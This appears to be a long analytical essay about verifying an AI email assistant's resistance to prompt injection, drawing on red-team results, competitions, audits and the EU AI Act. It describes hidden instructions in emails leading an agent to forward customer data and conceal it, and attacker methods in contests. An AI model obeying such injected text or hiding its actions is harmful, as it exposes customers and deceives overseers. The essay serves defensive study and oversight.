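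| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
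| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The safeguards in the last column are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

A better attacker raised the attack success rate in coding from 9% to 57%, although the model had not changed. For Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but was much less safe against the second, so a test with a weak attacker can even lead to the wrong conclusion about which of two models is more robust.

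Anthropic calls the conditions of the stronger test highly permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each try. The bank should therefore not expect 57% of hidden instructions to succeed, but it could not have treated 9% as the maximum either.

The stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 all came from requests that a separate filter for cybersecurity misuse had passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model answered about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The formula would put the upper bound on the success rate for those requests at 0.1%, but the filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have kept the most dangerous ones away.

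No attacks succeeded in the browser test, but the upper bound on the success rate depends on what counts as an independent trial. It is 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts are independent, and 2.7% if only the 110 scenarios are. The second figure is safer because the ten attempts in each scenario have a lot in common. Neither figure covers attacks designed to defeat the new safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models compared, so resistance to a third party's hidden instructions does not imply resistance to a malicious user. The September figures also do not apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

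OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model may stop some of the other 8.5%, so the success rate against the whole product may be lower. For prompt injection, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI results with low failure rates when the attack came directly through chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, which is how the attack reached the bank.

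### What the competitions counted

Public competitions test models against thousands of different attack ideas from humans. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3.4%. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, so these averages can't be simple shares of all attempts. On a selected subset of attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

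Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition on indirect attacks alone, with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. They counted 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A supervisor told only the 0.5% rate would probably not guess that over a third of the scenarios had a working attack.

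The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. This seems too strong, because the average includes many attempts by inexperienced people, and a skilled attacker may do much better than average.

The definition of success also lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then concealed it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes because the reply also had to meet the remaining criteria. Forwarding customer statements would be a disaster for the bank whether or not the assistant mentioned it afterwards.

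Other tests define a successful attack differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a human competition with ten models and five defences, in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The paper's automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task. If the bank's assistant forwarded the statements but never answered the mortgage enquiry, the attack would count under the rule for automated attacks but not under the competition's.

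### Attacks that nobody recognised

Concealed attacks are also a problem for the bank's own statistics, because the bank can count only the attacks that somebody or something recognised.

If 1,000 manipulations reach the assistant in a year, and a guardrail detects 54% of them and blocks every one it detects, the log will show 540 resisted attacks and no failures. The other 460 manipulations will appear in the log as ordinary, unlabelled emails.

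Those 460 attacks did not necessarily succeed. If the model itself ignored 99% of them, about five succeeded, and if it ignored half, 230 did. In both cases, the guardrail would have blocked all 540 attacks it labelled. Even a guardrail that recognised only ten attacks would get a perfect score on this measure, because it blocks whatever it labels.

The 54% is the recall that Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they ran inside secure hardware. Recall is the share of unsafe content that a guardrail catches. The test used chat messages rather than emails with hidden instructions, and Llama Guard 3 is an older guardrail, so the example only illustrates the problem.

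Jin and colleagues also found that only 59% of the items Llama Guard 3 flagged were unsafe. At that rate, for every 540 attacks the bank correctly blocked, it would also block about 375 harmless emails, and it might report all 915 as resisted attacks.

Current detectors appear to do better, but the available figures can't be compared directly with the 54% because they measure the reduction in successful attacks, not the share of all attacks detected. In Anthropic's coding test with the stronger attacker, adding the probes cut the success rate by 77% for Fable 5.1 and by 80% for Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, the rate fell by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. These differences suggest that a guardrail's performance with one model doesn't reliably predict its performance with another.

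A rise in resisted attacks is just as ambiguous. The bank may have attracted more attackers or bought a better detector.

### Choosing the best cases

So far the bank has shown the supervisor every attack it knows about, but it could show only some of them. Suppose it recognised 1,000 attacks, of which 100 succeeded, and it hands over the log entries for 300 of the 900 that failed. Each entry is genuine and has a valid inclusion proof. A supervisor who applied the formula to these 300 would conclude that the success rate was probably below 1%, when it was 10%.

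Duplicate attacks can also make the record look better than it is. If one clumsy email reached 300 of the bank's employees, the log may contain 300 resisted attacks that amount to a single test. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing hashes. If the bank salts its hashes, the supervisor needs the emails or the salts to identify duplicates.

The bank can also choose which published test results to quote. For Fable 5.1, it could cite an attack success rate of 0% from the browser test or 57% from the coding test, or say that attacks worked in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published all three figures together. Quoting only the 0% would be truthful, but the bank's assistant reads email, and none of the four tests in the table closely matches that task.

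### Getting a rate from the log

To keep the bank from choosing which entries to show, the supervisor can choose them instead. Once the bank has registered the top value and length of its log, the supervisor draws random entry numbers and asks for those entries and their emails.

The sample should include entries that the guardrail did not flag. Suppose the 1,000 manipulations were among 100,000 emails, and the guardrail flagged no legitimate ones. Then 99,460 emails passed the guardrail, and 460 of those, or 0.46%, were manipulations. A random sample of 300 would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. A sample of 1,000 would contain at least one about 99% of the time, but experts would have to read all 1,000 emails closely enough to notice a hidden instruction.

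Random sampling is a poor way to find successful attacks if they are rare. If only five of the 460 succeeded, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The supervisor would do better to search the whole log for forbidden events, such as messages to unapproved addresses.

The bank can also run a better detector over its old emails. OpenAI lists such after-the-event checks, which it calls "offline detection", among its own safeguards. A new detector that finds 90% of manipulations should find 414 of the 460 that the old one missed, leaving 46 undetected.

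Comparing the two detectors gives an estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose the old one found 540, the new one finds 900, and 486 are on both lists. The estimated total is

540 × 900 / 486 = 1,000

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent and that someone has removed the false alarms. If both detectors tend to miss the same well-hidden attacks, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. With an overlap of 530, for example, the estimate would be 917.

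Some successful attacks escape every detector but cause harm that people notice. If a customer's statements turn up in a fraud case, the bank can trace them to an outgoing message and from there to the email that triggered it. The trace shows that an entry labelled as an ordinary enquiry was a successful attack. Tracing only works for harm that someone discovers and connects to the bank, and only if the bank still has the entries.

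Tracing where outputs came from can also clear a system of a reported failure. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Outsiders had to take the company's word for this. Signed receipts for each output would have let them check at least which model had produced the examples.

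The last remedy is to replay the attack on the version that was running on 12 October, in an isolated copy with dummy customers. To measure robustness, the supervisor needs many runs with different seeds, because the same attack can fail once and work the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the most robust in the competition, only 50% or somewhat more worked again. If the attack in the bank's email works half the time, the assistant resisted it in October by luck and would have about one chance in a thousand of resisting it ten more times in a row.

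Three hundred replays without a failure would give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of that one email. To support a wider claim, the bank needs to test variants, and the results can depend on where those variants come from. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look more robust than it is. The tester should also be free to adapt the variants after seeing the results, as a real attacker would.

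Any rate from such a test will go out of date as attackers improve. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing how the test handled blocked requests.

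## Are automatic records better evidence than self-certification?

Instead of a log, the bank could give its supervisor a signed declaration that the assistant resists prompt injection, a certificate, an auditor's report or the findings of an outside examiner. A well-kept log is clearly better evidence than any of these of what happened on 12 October, but it is less obviously better for deciding whether the bank should keep using the assistant. Nobody appears to have compared these kinds of assurance for the security of AI systems, so the best evidence on how they compare comes from factories, trucks, cloud services and hiring software.

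### Five kinds of assurance

In self-certification, the bank vouches for itself. The EU's AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems do this. The other options involve outsiders, who examine different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to show a certification body that it has policies, clear responsibilities, a method for assessing AI risks and a routine for correcting mistakes. The standard sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, so in principle the bank could hold a certificate while its assistant obeyed a fair number of hidden instructions, as long as the bank had assessed that risk and decided how to handle it.

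A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, mainly those for security. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Auditors do this by sampling. If one of the bank's controls is a daily review of blocked emails, and the auditor checks 25 of the year's 365 reviews, the chance that the 12 October review is among them is about 7%.

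| Kind of assurance | What somebody asserts | Period covered | Who can check it | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The operator states that its system meets a requirement | Usually the day of signing | Nobody, unless a regulator demands the evidence behind it | The operator | The operator is mistaken, lies or never files a declaration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body states that the operator manages AI as the standard requires | Usually three years, with yearly checks | The certification body; others can only confirm that the certificate is genuine | The operator | The procedures are in order but the system is easy to manipulate |
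| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm states whether the controls worked | Usually three to twelve past months | The auditor, from samples; customers can usually read the report in confidence | The operator | The sample misses the failure, or the operator chose a scope that leaves it out |
| Verifiable log | The operator's software records what the system received and did | Each recorded moment | Anyone with the entries and an outside fingerprint | The operator | Entries are false or missing, or nobody reads them |
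| Examiner inside the company | An outside expert reports what he or she saw and tested | The weeks or months of the visit | The examiner; readers get what the company lets the examiner publish | The company, the state or donors | The examiner sees too little, can't publish the evidence or grows too close to the company |

Only the log relates to one particular date. An auditor or examiner could also investigate 12 October, but would have to start from the bank's records of that day. But a log contains only attacks that somebody has already tried. To learn about attacks that have not yet occurred, someone has to invent them and run them against the assistant. An audit helps with this only if it includes such tests, and a SOC 2 report can be complete without them.

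### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. But each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its software. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply will publish nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no such software.

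The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department kept incomplete records, handled complaints inconsistently and rarely went looking for violations. The department has agreed to adopt most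 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

The 17 instances are possible violations that no court has confirmed, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. The Comptroller also tested the department more than the employers. Still, one public body found 17 times as many problems as another did at the same companies, which suggests that a declaration is worth little if the authority receiving it lacks the staff or skill to check it.

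Even a published audit may cover only a narrow question. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit under the law that they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They note that researchers, and even some of the auditors, do not regard these audits as full evaluations of a hiring tool. The law requires a comparison of outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an employer can comply without anyone checking how its tool treats older or disabled applicants.

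The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later audit in which the state criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the March report had listed a record number of tools. That may be progress, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

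These findings apply quite well to AI security. X's annual risk reports had the same gap, since they never mentioned Grok. A bank supervisor has more power than the New York department, because it knows which banks exist and can demand their files. But it would still have to know that a bank used an AI assistant before it could ask for the assistant's records.

### Auditors whom the client pays

An outside auditor should be more objective than the bank, but for both ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 the bank chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what this arrangement does to the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, the economists and the state's pollution regulator put about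 half of 473 such plants under new rules:

- The plants could no longer choose their auditor, because the experiment assigned auditors at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund.
- Technicians went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. Their reports showed 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeated measurements showed 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

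This is the strongest study discussed here, because it randomly assigned plants to the new rules. It can't show which rule mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. The size of the effect may also be specific to Gujarat, whose old system Duflo and colleagues describe as "largely corrupted". Large accounting firms have reputations and licences to lose, but they also want clients to come back next year, so there is good reason to expect some bias in the same direction.

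An auditor of AI security could please a client by using a weak attacker, like the first one in the coding tests of Fable 5.1, and reporting the result accurately. The client could also ask three firms how they would test the assistant and hire the one with the least demanding plan.

The supervisor could use repeat measurements, as was done in Gujarat. Suppose the auditor reports that 300 attacks all failed, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 1%. The supervisor then has another team run 100 attacks on the same version, and nine succeed. If the true rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, the chance of nine or more successes would be less than one in a million. So either the auditor's attacks were much weaker or the auditor tested something else.

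This is easier with chimney emissions, because a technician measures the same pollutant with similar equipment and compares it with a legal limit. Two security teams can disagree in good faith about what counts as a fair attack, and no law sets how many successful prompt injections are too many. The supervisor would therefore have to agree on the types of attack, the number of attempts and the definition of success before judging the auditor by the difference in results.

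### Electronic logs in trucks

The United States tried automatic records on a large scale in road freight. Truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. They used to certify their own hours on paper, and many had a reason to cheat because nearly all are paid only for the miles they drive, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. Since 18 December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

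The government expected truck monitoring devices to reduce accidents caused by tired drivers. It forecast 1,844 fewer crashes, 562 fewer injuries and 26 fewer deaths every year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

According to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller combined millions of driver inspections with all crashes that federal rules require the authorities to record, from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed electronic logging devices (ELDs) before they became mandatory, so the researchers could compare them with small carriers, which mostly had not. They also separated the mandate's first months, when enforcement was light, from the later period of strict enforcement.

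| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Worst violations of the hours rules | Down about 36% soon after the mandate, and more than 50% under strict enforcement |
| Accidents, independent drivers with one truck | Up 11.6% |
| Accidents, carriers with 2 to 20 trucks | Up 9% |
| Unsafe driving, including speeding | Up for carriers of all sizes, and most among small and medium-sized carriers new to the devices |

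The figures for hours come from *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own summary in MH&L. The figures for accidents and unsafe driving come from Heavy Duty Trucking.

The records had the intended effect on what they measured. The effect was stronger once inspectors acted on them, so the inspectors deserve part of the credit. But accidents did not fall, and the researchers think that drivers tried to make up for lost time by driving faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours averaged 60 miles per hour, and would have to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in 11 hours.

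A critic in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* questions the finding about speed. He does not dispute the crash figures but has seen speeding violations decline, and he thinks drivers slowed down because many carriers installed speed monitoring along with the logging devices. Both accounts could be true of different fleets. The study ended within a year of the mandate, so accidents may have fallen later, once drivers and customers had adjusted their schedules. The accident figures alone do not prove that speeding caused the increase, but they are good evidence that accurate records of hours did not quickly bring the safety benefits the government had predicted.

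If the supervisor judges the bank's assistant only by how many hidden instructions it obeys, the bank could similarly make it reject every email with unusual formatting. The log would look excellent, but customers whose mail programs produce odd formatting would get no answer about their mortgages. Frustrated staff might paste those emails into an unlogged chatbot on their phones, where any hidden instructions could do more harm. To notice these problems, the supervisor would need to count the legitimate emails that went unanswered and ask what other AI tools the staff use.

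The trucking evidence also makes automatic records look better than they would for AI, because driving hours are easy to measure. A device can detect when the wheels are turning, and the total can be compared with the 11-hour limit. Manipulation has no such sensor, so a person or a program has to decide whether a piece of text was an attack and whether the assistant's response counts as resistance. A company's compliance and sales departments may well decide differently. The trucking results are therefore probably close to the best case for how much a record can change the behaviour it measures.

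Self-certification also remains under the mandate, because the makers of logging devices certify to the government that their own products meet the technical rules. An inspector who trusts the record of a driver's hours therefore also trusts the manufacturer.

### FedRAMP and continuous evidence

A cloud service generally has to pass an assessment under a government programme called FedRAMP before a US federal agency can use it. FedRAMP (2025) admits that final authorisations used to take more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

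FedRAMP describes its older route as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". A new route, FedRAMP 20x, asks companies for regularly updated evidence, much of it automatic. For example, a company runs a program that repeatedly checks that every administrator account needs two forms of identification to log in and reports any exception, instead of just stating the rule in a document. The bank could check its guardrail the same way, with an hourly test to confirm that version 14 of the outgoing mail policy is switched on and still blocks a set of known attacks.

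FedRAMP tested the idea in stages:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | The first pilot, for low-risk services, received 26 complete submissions; FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | The second pilot, for services of moderate risk, received 14 qualifying submissions |
| 6 March 2026 | The first services in the second pilot received authorisations |
| 2 November 2026 | FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, the second most demanding of four classes |

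FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* attributes the unfinished reviews to unexpected demand. Within twelve weeks, FedRAMP received 26 submissions, about as many as the old process completed in an average year. That comparison favors the new route because the pilot's requirements were lighter. People also still have to judge the evidence, even when software can produce it quickly. FedRAMP (2026) limited the first group in the second pilot to three companies to meet its deadline.

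The results so far concern speed and feasibility. FedRAMP's dated list of its actions up to 16 November 2026 contains no comparison of security breaches between services on the old and new routes. Such a comparison would have meant little, because the only full Class C certification was two weeks old.

FedRAMP's claim that under 20x the evidence "always accurately reflects the service's current status" is too strong, because the company writes the programs that do the checking. A program that checks only 90 of 100 administrator accounts can report every hour that all is well. For AI, an hourly test with known attacks would quickly reveal that someone had turned off the guardrail, but it would also miss a new attack that the guardrail has never been able to stop.

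The programme's less ambitious practice of sending test messages may be more instructive. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to reach cloud companies about an emergency security directive, but its messages "systematically failed" to arrive because companies that had already passed an assessment had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP now sends test messages every quarter and checks who responds. A supervisor who sends test emails to the bank's assistant would be applying the same principle.

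The older kind of audit still has a role too. Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* describes a proposal to admit companies at the lowest level if they have an existing security assessment and a temporary mapping of it to some of FedRAMP's indicators. FedRAMP has since accepted SOC 2 Type II reports for this purpose.

### Examiners inside the company

An examiner who works inside a company can look for documents that nobody offered and ask staff what the documents leave out. Two of the largest AI developers began trying this in autumn 2026.

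Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models. This arrangement is better than the one in Gujarat, where plants paid their auditors directly, but METR still needs Anthropic's consent for access.

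Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions, however, and it soon did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report published on 5 November about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

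A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because both were commercially sensitive and could help other developers. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) concedes that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, but it is still organisational attestation. A published hash of the full report would at least let a committee that later obtained the text confirm that nobody had changed it.

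OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms that two of them have published give a good idea of the limits:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.
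- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo may explain in public how the conditions limited its work.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another odd rule that Apollo accepted. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. So an outside examiner can publish some of what it learns only if the company certifies it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal, but that gives readers only a hint, not evidence.

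OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

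None of this work is about a bank's email assistant, and having six people spend four months examining one would be excessive. This approach makes more sense at a developer whose product thousands of banks use. An examiner there could try new attacks, find out which test results the developer left unpublished and ask engineers which ones worry them. An examiner would be little help in establishing what happened on 12 October, because they would have arrived after it happened.

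Examiners also need good records. Transluce will review many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and METR will get monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If a company could edit these records before handing them over, even an excellent examiner might not notice. With a tamper-evident log, the examiner could at least rule out later edits and focus on what the company failed to record.

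Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with a list of the developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This approach would also suit the bank's supervisor. An examiner could test the claim that "no message has gone to an unapproved address since 1 October", but "our assistant is secure" is too vague to test.

### The case for self-certification

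Despite New York's experience, the best argument for self-certification is that the alternatives are expensive and regulators have few staff. New York's department struggled to review 32 companies, and FedRAMP could not finish 26 submissions in time. If a supervisor had to inspect the logs of every firm with an AI assistant, most of the logs would probably go unread. Self-certification lets the supervisor reserve inspectors for the systems that could do the most damage.

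Small firms object that logging is especially burdensome for them. The hashing in a verifiable log costs almost nothing, but somebody has to store the emails safely, look after the keys and answer the auditor's questions. Unlike a large bank, a mortgage broker with five employees has no staff for this. OOIDA, an association of independent truckers, told the US Senate that the logging mandate was "massively expensive". OOIDA is an interested party, but the study found the largest rise in accidents among the smallest carriers, which supports part of its case. The broker's software supplier could keep the log for all its customers more cheaply, but it would then hold the evidence about its own product.

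Confidentiality is another reason to prefer declarations. A detailed log contains customers' messages and working attacks, and a company that hands it over must also trust the recipient's security. White's letter shows that a company can have commercial reasons to withhold records too, even after it has let examiners in. Salted hashes and partial disclosure reduce the problem for a single email, but they don't help much when the supervisor wants to read a whole month of logs.

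Finally, somebody can be punished for a false declaration. If a log entry wrongly reads "blocked", the bank can blame a bug in the program that produced it. A director who signs a statement takes responsibility for it. Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, for example, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report risks up to 20 years in prison. Ofcom's fines for inaccurate answers follow the same principle.

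Liability deters lies only if someone is likely to discover them. Suppose a false declaration saves the bank a sum G, the fine is F and the chance of discovery is q. A bank that cares only about money will lie if

G > q · F

If the fine for lying is £1 million and the chance of discovery is 1%, lying pays whenever it saves more than £10,000. If the chance rises to 20%, lying pays only when it saves more than £200,000. The declaration also has to be specific enough that someone could show it was false. X's description of its controls as "managed", for example, would be hard to disprove in court.

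A log and a declaration are more useful together than either is alone. A log raises q because it preserves evidence that the bank might later want to change. But it can't prove that it is complete, and a director can be held responsible for that. A director could sign a statement for the bank that its October log contains every email the assistant received and every message it sent, and that staff searched the log for messages to unapproved addresses. If one of the supervisor's test emails then turned out to be missing, the supervisor would have evidence that a named director had signed a false statement, as well as a gap in the log.

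## Which AI rules require logs, and how strong must the logs be?

The best-known legal duty to keep AI logs is in the EU's AI Act, but it probably doesn't cover the bank's email assistant. The Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and answering mortgage enquiries is not on its list of high-risk uses. If the bank let the assistant judge whether applicants could afford a loan, the duty would apply, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

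That list, Annex III of the Act, also covers certain uses in hiring, education and policing. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own tool on another company's model is both.

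### The duties for high-risk systems

Suppose, then, that the assistant does assess loan applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text on record-keeping, it must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
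- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events matter. The Act therefore doesn't require the specific fields in the bank's record of 12 October, such as the hash of the email or the version of the guardrail policy.

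Under Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. An entry from 12 October would have to be kept until 12 April, so it should still be available to the supervisor who asks in March. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

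Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If another company hosts the model, that company may hold the only record of which version ran. The bank can deal with this in its contract, since Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

If the authorities make a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the documents that show the system complies and to give access to the logs it controls. The article does not require the provider to prove that the logs are the original ones.

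Article 15 covers manipulation itself. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden instruction in an email fits the description well. The article also sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a provider that measured a rate of 2% could not tell from the Act alone whether it complied.

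In most cases, the provider makes that judgement itself. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) confirms. Even their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. A credit-scoring provider always assesses itself, so its declaration that its logging and security are adequate is self-certification.

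Manufacturers of products under Annex I follow the assessment procedure in the safety law for those products. If that law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following official standards, those that do so must also have applied standards or common specifications for the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs and robustness.

### Incidents

Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

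Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the assistant had forwarded the customer statements, the bank might have had to report a breach of its customers' right to data protection. A resisted attack is not a serious incident, so authorities will learn about some attacks that worked but almost nothing about those that failed. Nobody could calculate an attack success rate from these reports.

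Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider normally has to report an incident as soon as it finds a likely link to its system, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer has to tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's 2025 draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

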